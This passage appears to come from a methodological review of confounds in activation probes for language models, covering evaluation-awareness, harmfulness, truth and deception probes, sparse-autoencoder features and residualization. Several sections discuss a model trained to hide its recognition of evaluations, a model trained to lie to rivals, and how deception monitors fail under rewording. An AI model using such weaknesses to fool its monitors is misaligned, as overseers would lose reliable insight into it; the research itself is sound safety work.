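The two test sets differ in topic, style and length, which Heidari and colleagues list as a limitation. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the 16 pairs hold style and content fixed. This argument holds for how they built the direction, but it doesn't show why MASK prompts score differently on it. Concept vectors can overlap even when the training pairs are matched, so a role-play instruction, for example, could make a prompt score as more test-like whether or not the model represents it as a test.

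Some results do look like a mixture of influences. The AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. For Nemotron3-49B, averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. The ranking was therefore reversed, even though the direction had pointed the expected way for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the benchmarks used to set the decision threshold. A general signal of evaluation should have the same sign on every benchmark, whereas the sign could change if the direction partly tracks style or topic.

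In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested a direction from the same 16 pairs against a label that doesn't depend on the source. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in words. The sign labels each prompt, so they could compare prompts within a single dataset. They derived the direction from the original model and used it to read the trained model's activations just before that model began to reason.

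| Dataset | AUROC for predicting the sign |
|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 |
| BBH | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.443 |

The direction was near or below chance on three of the four datasets. The exception was BBH, whose prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The direction's score of 0.931 on BBH is therefore poor evidence that it detects anything beyond the opening of the prompt.

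The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared on 99.7% of MMLU prompts but only 5% of HarmBench prompts, so it mostly depends on whether the prompt looks like a test question. Layout isn't the only factor, because telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the MMLU rate to 0.1%. The extra training may also have changed how the model represents evaluation, which would make a direction from the original model work less well on the trained one. Still, adding that direction to the trained model's activations raised the HarmBench rate from 5% to about 41%. The matched pairs seem to produce a direction that can influence this behaviour but doesn't reliably detect it.

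### Harmless requests with the wording of harmful ones

Devbunova changed the format of a request and kept its content. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for malicious requests by keeping the format and changing the content. Such probes usually train on harmful prompts from one collection and ordinary instructions from another, so harmfulness is confounded with source, just as evaluation was. The paper's probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. A simple classifier that used only words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

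To separate harm from phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in each prompt and keep its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They tested probes on 24 combinations of three models, two collections of ordinary instructions used for training, and four collections of harmful prompts. Accuracy fell by 63 to 91 points.

The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the cleaned prompts "benign". They flagged the rest, including most of the requests like the one about bread. The paper isn't fully consistent about this scoring, since one caption describes accuracy on the cleaned prompts as high. But its next experiment makes sense only if "benign" is the correct answer. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, and the paper says the probes then correctly identified the prompts as benign.

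Cleaning removed most of the words that made a request dangerous but kept the opening phrase, sentence structure, length and other habits of the original collection. Cleaning may also have added a cue. GPT-4o was told to use substitutes that sound or look like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Such odd phrases are unlikely in ordinary instructions, so the probe may have flagged some cleaned prompts for their strangeness. Paraphrasing would also remove much of that strangeness, so the recovery doesn't show that sentence structure alone was responsible.

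The results fill three cells of a 2×2 design. The figures here are for probes trained with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, as the benign data, and they cover AdvBench and HarmBench.

| | Phrasing of the harmful collection | Changed phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Nearly all flagged | Not tested |
| Harmless request | 64% to 79% flagged | 0% to 17% flagged |

The harmless row shows that phrasing had a large effect. The first column suggests that harmful words had a smaller one, since removing them stopped the probes from flagging roughly a fifth to a third of the prompts. Filling in the missing cell would show whether the probes still flag a harmful request in unfamiliar phrasing.

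Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by testing probes on collections of harmful prompts that weren't in the training data. Probes trained on one of two other harmful collections flagged at most 43% of AdvBench prompts and 31% of HarmBench prompts, and in one case none. Harmful content alone was evidently not enough to trigger these probes. But a new collection also brings new topics, so this isn't a clean test of phrasing.

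The models may still represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether prompts were safe, accuracy was at least 96.5% on both harmful and ordinary collections. But those figures are for the original prompts, so the same phrasing may have helped the models answer correctly.

The cleaned prompts could also be useful as training data. If a probe were trained to separate each harmful request from its cleaned version, the two classes would match in source, length and grammar. Vocabulary would then be the most likely shortcut. Wang and colleagues found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", so the benign half of the training data would also need such requests.

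## Does the signal survive rewording?

Even when source and layout are balanced, a probe may have learned a single word, such as "examiner", instead of the claimed property. To check, the researcher has to test the probe on text with the same meaning in other words, and on text with the opposite meaning in nearly the same words.

### Four ways to change the wording

Suppose the training prompts announce a test with "Your teacher will mark this answer."

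| Control | Example | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "Your teacher will keep this answer." | Differences in length, topic, layout and source | The word "mark" |
| Paraphrase set | "This one counts towards your grade." | Reliance on any single word | Shared vocabulary, such as words about school |
| Negation | "Your teacher will not mark this answer." | The link between "mark" and the property | The word "not" |
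| Held-out template | Halfway through a conversation, a pupil mentions that the exam has started | Reliance on one sentence frame or position | Anything the old and new templates share |

Paraphrasing can remove the word "mark" from a prompt that still announces a test. Negating the prompt keeps the word but removes the announcement. Because negation also adds "not", some prompts that do announce a test should contain "not" as well, such as "This is not a practice question."

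New words and new templates need separate tests, because a mechanism could work with new nouns but still depend on the position of the names in the sentence. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a model has to complete sentences like "When Ann and Tom went to the harbour, Tom gave a coin to" with the right name. Swapping in new places and objects changed little. The model favoured the correct name by 3.47 logits (units of log-odds), compared with 3.73 for the original wording, and disabling one internal feature reduced this preference by an average of 0.79 instead of 0.89. The study tests new names and a new sentence frame separately.

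### Has the paraphrase kept the property?

A probe that fails on paraphrases may be right if the rewording changed the property being probed. For example, "Few people read the report" and "A few people read the report" share almost every word but suggest opposite things. Automatic similarity scores are a poor check because such pairs tend to score as nearly identical. A better check is to have people label the paraphrases without seeing the originals, and to discard any whose label has changed. A language model can do a first pass, preferably not the one that wrote the paraphrases.

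If the property is something the model does, such as lying, the researcher has to collect and label new responses to the reworded prompts, because the model may respond differently to them.

A paraphrase can also change too little. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) took correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions and put phrases such as "To be precise," and "Simply put," in front of them. In the part of activation space that separates correct from incorrect answers, the variance between answers was 17.4 times the variance between versions of one answer. A probe with a training AUROC of 0.998 lost 7.2% on reworded answers to new questions. The signal evidently survives a short lead-in. But every version contains the original answer word for word, so the signal could still come from differences in wording between the correct and incorrect answers.

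As with changes of layout, the same paraphraser should reword both classes. The researcher should also score the same items in their original wording, with the same model and settings, to check whether the rewording caused any drop in score.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

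On affirmative statements, a probe can seem to detect truth when it only detects which words go together. The place and the country go together in the true statement "Paris is in France" but not in the false statement "Paris is in Japan". Negation separates this association from truth, because "Paris is not in France" is false even though "Paris" and "France" go together. Human brain responses can also follow association rather than truth. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested an older language model using negation items from a 1983 study of the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger for unexpected words. In the 1983 study, the N400 was smaller for "bird" than for "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a".

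In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler modelled truth with two dimensions instead of one, which separates it from grammatical polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). A simplified version is

$$a=\tau\,g+\tau p\,s$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $g$ points towards truth in both kinds of sentence, while the contribution of $s$ reverses under negation. If all the training statements are affirmative, $p$ is always 1 and the difference of means is $2(g+s)$, so adding more affirmative statements can't separate the two vectors.

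Suppose $g$ and $s$ are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2. Projected onto $g+s$, affirmative statements score 5 if true and −5 if false. Negated statements score −3 if true and 3 if false, so the AUROC falls from 1 on affirmative statements to 0 on negated ones. Training on equal numbers of both kinds gives the direction $2g$, which ranks every true statement above every false one.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, however, their AUROC was about 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers they handled negation well. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing a different layer, and accuracy on affirmative statements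 would not reveal the problem.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that training probes on statements together with their opposites improves transfer. It also trained probes to distinguish likely text from unlikely text. These probes classified truth well on datasets where true statements tended to be likely, but did worse than chance on some where true statements tended to be unlikely. Text likelihood is therefore another confound in truth datasets, though it can't fully explain the truth probes' results.

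When a probe fails on reworded statements, the model may be part of the cause. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that failure on negation depends more on the choice of model than on the probe, though it leniently counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1 gave similar results whether the query used "true/false", "valid/invalid" or "yes/no", but Gemma-2's results varied a lot, mostly in its early layers.

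### Retraining the probe on reworded text

Most of these tests apply a trained probe to new wording. If the probe fails, it may have learned the old wording, or the model may represent the property differently, or not at all, in the new wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training and testing a new probe on each reworded version of a dataset.

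They used ten models and four datasets of true and false statements or answers. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the sentences, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from Star Wars, or translated them into French or Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives each token. If every token has a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. In an OLMo model, whose training data are public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in those data (the correlation between perplexity and phrase frequency was −0.69).

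Haller and colleagues then fitted a line that predicts AUROC from average perplexity across the versions of a dataset. A more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises. The table gives some of their slopes for a nonlinear probe.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
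| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations are brittle in every model family. The results for Llama and OLMo fit this, and in Llama-3.1-8B the loss was about as steep on questions that the model answers correctly. The Gemma-3 results fit poorly, because six of the eight slopes are within two standard errors of zero, but they aren't clear evidence of robustness either. With a linear probe, seven of the eight Gemma slopes were 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which could mean that the signal was perfectly stable or that the probe was at chance throughout. Haller and colleagues excluded a small Llama model from their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its AUROC started at only 0.59.

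The slopes are also hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope can't go below −1, and theirs reach −5.30. If the slopes are instead per unit of perplexity, a large model whose perplexity rises only slightly with typos could have a steep slope even if its AUROC fell no further than a small model's. Readers therefore need the raw drops in AUROC to judge the claim that the 70B model is the least robust.

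A drop after retraining could have causes other than the model's representation of truth. A typo can damage the name that makes a statement true. The probes read the final token, and Yoda's word order puts a different word there. Haller and colleagues chose each probe's layer on the original text and kept it for the reworded versions, so the information might still be readable at another layer.

On negated statements, however, new activation probes did as well as on the originals, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the trained probes. The two-dimensional model predicts this result, because a probe trained only on negated statements would learn $g-s$, which works for them. Translation was a problem for the perplexity measure because it lowered the AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity.

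If a fixed probe fails on new wording but a retrained one succeeds, the information is still present and the first probe was too narrow. If both fail, the model's representation may depend on wording, provided the text still contains the information and the researcher has checked other layers. Whether the signal survives rewording also affects whether it counts as a representation at all. Yetman counts behaviour as robust only if minor perturbations don't disrupt it, and a state that disappears after a few typos is a weak candidate for supporting such behaviour.

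### From 0.9997 to chance

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Zolfaghari trained two LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) for each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes could tell the activations of the two resulting versions apart with an AUROC of at least 0.9997.

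Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. The direction from the original questions scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on all three sets. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on surface phrasing.

Other results in the same paper make it hard to believe that the probes depended on the original phrasing. The probes also transferred to MMLU, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in four of the five models. MMLU questions about chemistry or world history differ from the TruthfulQA questions far more than a paraphrase does, so a direction tied to phrasing should have failed on them too. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.587 with replaced words, 0.593 with new sentence structure and 0.579 after back-translation. If phrasing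 were the cause, replacing a few words should probably lower the score less than restructuring the sentence.

A factor common to all three tests may explain the results. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the adapters in the paraphrase experiment may have had different settings from those in the main one. This difference could matter a great deal because adapters leave strong traces of their own. When Zolfaghari trained two adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. A direction that partly reflects the difference between one pair of adapters might fail on another pair even with the original wording.

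The paper gives no score for the original wording of the 106 questions with these adapters, and it reports no check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. If the score on the original wording were near 1, that would point to the rewording as the cause of the drop, while a score near 0.55 would point to the adapters. The drop is a good reason to distrust the original 0.9997 as evidence of an honesty signal, but it is weak evidence that wording explains that score.

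### When "wait" passes for reasoning

Wording can also mislead researchers who look for signals with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary. Its training penalises using many vectors at once, so most weights are zero at any token. Each vector, together with its weight, is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning.

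Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and picking the features that differ most. Worked solutions often contain "wait" where the writer stops to reconsider, so a feature that responds only to that word will stand out. Strengthening that feature may make the model write "wait" more often and then check its answer, since checking often follows that word in its training data. The feature only detects a word, but this change in behavior can be mistaken for causal evidence that it is a reasoning feature.

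Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show why the sparsity penalty could favour such cue words. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation $h$ is a fixed cue plus variation spread over many other directions. The autoencoder chooses weights $z$ for its dictionary $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert h-Wz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

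If the dictionary vectors are at right angles and have length one, each weight's size is the amount of that vector in $h$ minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if the amount is less than $\lambda/2$. Take $\lambda=1$, a cue of size 3, and 100 other directions of size 0.3 each. The cue and the rest have equal length, because $100\times0.3^2=3^2$, but the autoencoder keeps 2.5 of the cue and nothing of the rest. Real autoencoders' dictionaries don't meet these conditions, and Ma and colleagues offer the model only as motivation for their experiments.

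Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They scored each feature on a text by its highest activation at any token, so a single "wait" could give a text a high score. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

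This range includes effects as weak as 0.2 standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main combinations, inserting the words had a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations) on 23% to 66% of the features. Cue words therefore explain many of these features well, but not the full 90%.

From the features that didn't respond, Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 per combination, 248 in total. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detects and then try to show that it doesn't track reasoning. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that shouldn't. Ordinary text counted if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed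 below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The test is deliberately strict. A feature that tracks reasoning most of the time can still fail if a persistent search finds a few exceptions. Gemini also both wrote the counterexamples and interpreted the results. A useful check would be to run the protocol on a feature with a fairly obvious meaning, such as one for French text, to see whether any feature can pass. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing two sets of text. A feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and the model might spread reasoning over many features or represent it nonlinearly.

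### Training on several styles

A probe that fails on new wording may need more varied training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models that answered factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. Probes on the last token of the answer had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When Kumar also told the models to answer in a style, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a child, the AUROC for the 27B model fell to an average of 0.485 over eight styles.

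Kumar then added answers in four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four. The results below are for the 27B model.

| Unseen style | Plain training, layer 27 | Plain training, layer 34 | Four styles added, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
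| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the apparent recovery Kumar reports, from 0.485 to 0.983, came with a change of layer. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse, but the second experiment used a different layer, where a probe with no added styles already reached 0.921. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, where the added styles raised the average by 0.062. The 4B model had a similar gain, from 0.916 to 0.979. These gains are useful, especially for sarcasm.

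The better probe may still not detect lying. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. Kumar's original probes separated these examples from honest answers just as well as they separated actual lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for each group in the 4B and 27B models. This suggests the probes detect the instruction, although Kumar notes that they could also be detecting an intention to deceive.

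Adding styles helps because honest and deceptive answers then appear in the same styles, so a pirate accent no longer predicts the label. The instruction to lie still predicts it perfectly. Breaking that link in the same way would require honest answers given under an instruction to lie and knowingly false answers given without one. Kumar's data already contain correct answers given under an instruction to lie, which could serve as the honest examples, but the knowingly false answers are much harder to collect.

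## When can a confound be removed after the data are collected?

Sometimes a researcher can't collect the examples that would break the link between a label and a confound, such as the knowingly false answers that Kumar's data lacked. The researcher can instead use residualization, which subtracts the confound's estimated effect from the activations. This works only if the existing data include some cases that break that link.

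### How residualization works

For the exam prompts, the confounds might be the token count and whether the prompt has lettered options. The researcher divides the prompts into folds and does the following for each one:

1. Using only the training prompts, fit a separate regression for each entry of the activation, with the confounds as predictors.
2. Use these regressions to predict the activations of both the training and the held-out prompts, and subtract the predictions.
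3. Train the probe on what remains of the training activations, and score it on what remains of the held-out ones.

The residual for entry $j$ of an activation is

$$r_j=a_j-\Big(\hat\beta_{j0}+\sum_k\hat\beta_{jk}\,c_k\Big)$$

where $c_k$ is the prompt's value on confound $k$ and the $\hat\beta$ terms are the intercept and slopes from the training prompts. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, the study of whether activations predict a working program, refitted all 2,560 of its regressions in each of 50 random splits. Neuroscientists use the same procedure. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* subtracted the effects of eight confounds, including average luminance, from every sensor's recording of brain activity before decoding it.

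If the researcher fits the confound regressions to the whole dataset, the held-out prompts help determine the slopes, which can bias the score. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared this approach with fitting the regressions within each cross-validation fold. It predicted people's sex from brain scans after removing the effects of brain size and age. Fitting within folds gave estimates closer to the performance on new data, but the four removal procedures tested gave mixed results when the confounds were distributed differently in the new data.

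As with length, the fitted line has to approximate each confound's effect reasonably well, and the classes have to overlap in their confound values. The classes in the code study seem to overlap enough, because prompt length alone predicted success only weakly.

### How much of a real signal does the regression remove?

Residualization removes too little if the researcher has missed a confound, measured it badly, or fitted a straight line to a curved effect. It can also remove part of the signal, which is easier to overlook because a lower score looks like a successful correction.

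Suppose a model does represent being tested, and the researcher regresses its activations on a single confound. The share of the target's contribution to the difference of means that survives is

$$1-\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the label and the confound. In the exam example, 80 of the 100 exam prompts have lettered options and none of the chat messages do, so $\rho^2$ is 2/3. Regressing out lettered options would remove their whole linear effect, but also two-thirds of the being-tested signal. This happens because prompts with options are more often tests, so the slope for options includes part of the effect of being tested.

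The researcher can avoid this by including the label as a predictor in the regressions and then subtracting only the part of the prediction that comes from the confounds. The slope for lettered options then comes from comparing the 80 exam prompts that have them with the 20 that don't. Held-out prompts don't need a label for the subtraction. This still assumes that lettered options would have the same effect in chat messages, which the researcher can't check unless some chat messages have them. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, likewise recommend estimating the effects of the confounds and the main variable in one model. They note that the estimates are unbiased only if the model includes all relevant variables and the researcher has measured them reliably.

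An obvious way to check the result is to train a probe for the confound on the residuals and confirm that it fails. But the probe should often succeed. Suppose the subtraction works perfectly, so that lettered options no longer make any difference among exam prompts. Write $m_{exam}$ and $m_{chat}$ for the two average residuals, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ for the share of exam prompts among prompts with and without options. The average residual with options then differs from the average without them by

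$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_{exam}-m_{chat})$$

Here $\pi_1$ is 1 and $\pi_0$ is 20/120, so the difference is five-sixths of the being-tested signal. A probe can still predict lettered options because they are correlated with tests. To make the probe fail, the researcher would have to erase the being-tested signal or leave an effect of options among the exam prompts.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises whenever two binary labels are associated. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes using *LEACE* (2023), which erases a label from activations by equalising the class means while changing the activations as little as possible. Erasing one attribute across all images still left it readable among images that shared the other. It is therefore better to probe for the confound within each class, using held-out data. On the data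 used for the erasure, a linear probe for the erased label performs at chance by construction.

### Three reasoning types from three datasets

This matters for the result of Sahoo and colleagues, whose probe identified with 100% accuracy which type of reasoning a question required. They took 250 deductive questions from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive ones (choosing the best explanation) from αNLI. They then used ridge regression, which shrinks its slopes slightly towards zero, to predict the activations from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy on the residuals was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation.

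The drop would have occurred even if the model represented the three types of reasoning well, because regressing on the source amounts to subtracting each dataset's mean, and each dataset contains only one type of reasoning. The following example uses two invented questions of each type, with two numbers per activation.

| Type and source | Activations | Mean | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive, LogiQA | (5, 1), (7, 3) | (6, 2) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) |
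| Inductive, ARC | (1, 5), (3, 7) | (2, 6) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) |
| Abductive, αNLI | (0, 0), (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1), (1, 1) |

A linear probe can separate the three types before the subtraction but not after it, because the residuals are the same for every type. This is true whether the original means differed because of reasoning, vocabulary or anything else. *LEACE* proves more generally that if all class means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. Ridge regression leaves some of the means behind, but with 250 questions per source and an ordinary penalty the amount would be tiny.

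Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the source may remove genuine signal, and they leave a test without it to future work. That test wouldn't settle the question. Only the αNLI questions have two options, so removing the effect of option count also removes the average difference between abductive questions and the rest. When the researchers compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe remained nearly perfect. If it still worked after the effects of option count and length were removed, the datasets' different vocabularies could be the reason.

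Another result in the paper looks like an error. The paper reports that a classifier given only the number of options had an accuracy of 33.3%, which is chance, yet cites this as confirmation that option count is an easily exploited feature. A working classifier could get 500 of the 750 questions right (66.7%) by labeling every two-option question abductive and every four-option question deductive. One possible cause is that the recorded option count was the same for every question.

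Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. They treat this as only slightly above chance and conclude that the model uses a uniform reasoning strategy. But with 750 answers, 42.5% is about five standard errors above the chance rate of 33.3%. The excess could come from differences in topic between the datasets, so it isn't good evidence for distinct strategies, but it doesn't support a uniform strategy either.

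Therefore, neither the original 100% nor the 33.5% is evidence about whether the model represents types of reasoning. The two explanations are aliased in this design, so no regression can separate them. It would be more informative to look for different kinds of reasoning within one dataset, such as LogiQA, as the paper suggests.

### A nonlinear probe can give the opposite answer

Residualization uses each held-out item's value on the confound. If the confound is identical to the label, as in the three-dataset design, the subtraction encodes the label in the held-out data. A linear probe can't use this information, but a nonlinear one may be able to.

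Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and its average is 0.6 in one class and 0.5 in the other. Subtracting each class's average from its own values leaves 0.4 or −0.6 in the first class and 0.5 or −0.5 in the second. These four values identify the class perfectly, although the original feature was almost useless for predicting it.

In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a dataset about which bank customers would open a term deposit, using the label itself as the confound. A decision tree, which classifies items by a series of thresholds, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after the confound was removed. It also reached 0.98 when they shuffled every feature before the removal, so the score no longer depended on any real information about the customers. Removing the label as a confound improved a small neural network's score in seven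 of ten datasets.

The leak can occur even when the confound is only partly correlated with the label. When simulated confounds correlated with the label at between 0.2 and 0.8, removing them raised performance in five of the ten datasets. The leakage also depends on how the features are distributed. In a simulation with features unrelated to the target, skewed features produced leakage but normally distributed ones didn't. Activations can contain a few extreme values, so researchers shouldn't assume that activations are immune to leakage. Repeating the analysis with shuffled activations would expose many such leaks, though Hamdan and colleagues found a case that this check missed.

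### Adding cases in which the explanations disagree

When two explanations are aliased, the researcher needs new data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with probes for truth. It uses a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Asked by | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
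| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A truth probe trained on the ally trials, where the model is honest, might measure the prescribed answer instead. The two are the same on every ally trial, so the labels can't determine which one the probe measures. Residualization wouldn't help, because removing the prescribed answer would also remove the truth. If a researcher then uses the probe to monitor the rival trials, where the two labels are opposites, its AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer will always add up to 1.

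Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe trained on the ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The first probe's low score for the truth therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

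This second probe can't be relying only on the prescribed answer, because that would give the wrong label on every rival trial. It also can't be a linear combination of the prescribed answer and the questioner's identity. The truth equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and identity reproduces that pattern. The answer letters also changed on every trial, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting which letter the model would write.

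Even perfect accuracy on new ally trials doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts with instructions to deceive rivals. For one of these prompts, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt's ally trials with a probe trained under a different system prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs for the truth on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

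Jayabahu's main experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of breaking the tie, because the probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as much data. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models tested on this version deceived rivals reliably.

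Jayabahu claims only that a score below chance isn't enough to show that the truth has disappeared, not that aliasing explains published failures of deception probes. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which the developers of a monitor may not have.

### Subtracting scores instead of activations

A researcher can subtract a text baseline's score from the probe's score instead of correcting the activations. Hewitt and colleagues showed that this can miss a real contribution from the activations, and *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows that it can also make them appear to contribute when they don't.

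Braun was looking for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the questions later used to test it. A probe tries to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model hasn't seen. At layer $\ell$, the excess separability is

$$\Delta_\ell=\mathrm{BA}_\ell-\mathrm{BA}_{nuis}$$

where $\mathrm{BA}_\ell$ is the probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two classes) and $\mathrm{BA}_{nuis}$ is the accuracy of a baseline. The baseline combines token embeddings, short character sequences, counts such as length, and the probabilities that another model gives the text.

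In simulations without any contamination, Braun tested the largest $\Delta_\ell$ over all layers. The false positive rate was 3% when the baseline had 96 features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. Adding features made the baseline harder to fit to a few hundred questions, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe's lead over it grew. Making the baseline more thorough could therefore make a false finding of contamination more likely.

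Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes with depth, using weights $w_\ell$ that add up to zero:

$$T=\sum_\ell w_\ell\left(\mathrm{BA}_\ell-\mathrm{BA}^{placebo}_\ell\right)$$

A baseline that is the same at every layer would cancel out of this sum. But differences in wording can become easier or harder for a probe to detect in deeper layers. To estimate this effect, Braun splits some of the reference questions into two groups with different surface features and trains a placebo probe to separate them. The model has seen neither group, so the placebo's accuracy shows how detection of surface differences changes with depth. In a simulation where that accuracy rose steeply with depth, subtracting the placebo reduced the false positive rate from 72% to 5%.

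Braun then applied the method to real models.

| Questions or texts | Baseline accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, divided by date | 0.855 to 0.856 | No verdict |
| Two parts of the Pile, training against validation data | 0.490 to 0.521 | No signal in four tests |
| PIQA, with a random part added to the training data | 0.508 to 0.515 | No signal in four tests |

For WikiMIA, the baseline could already separate the two sets, so Braun's method doesn't allow a conclusion about memorisation, whatever the probe's score.

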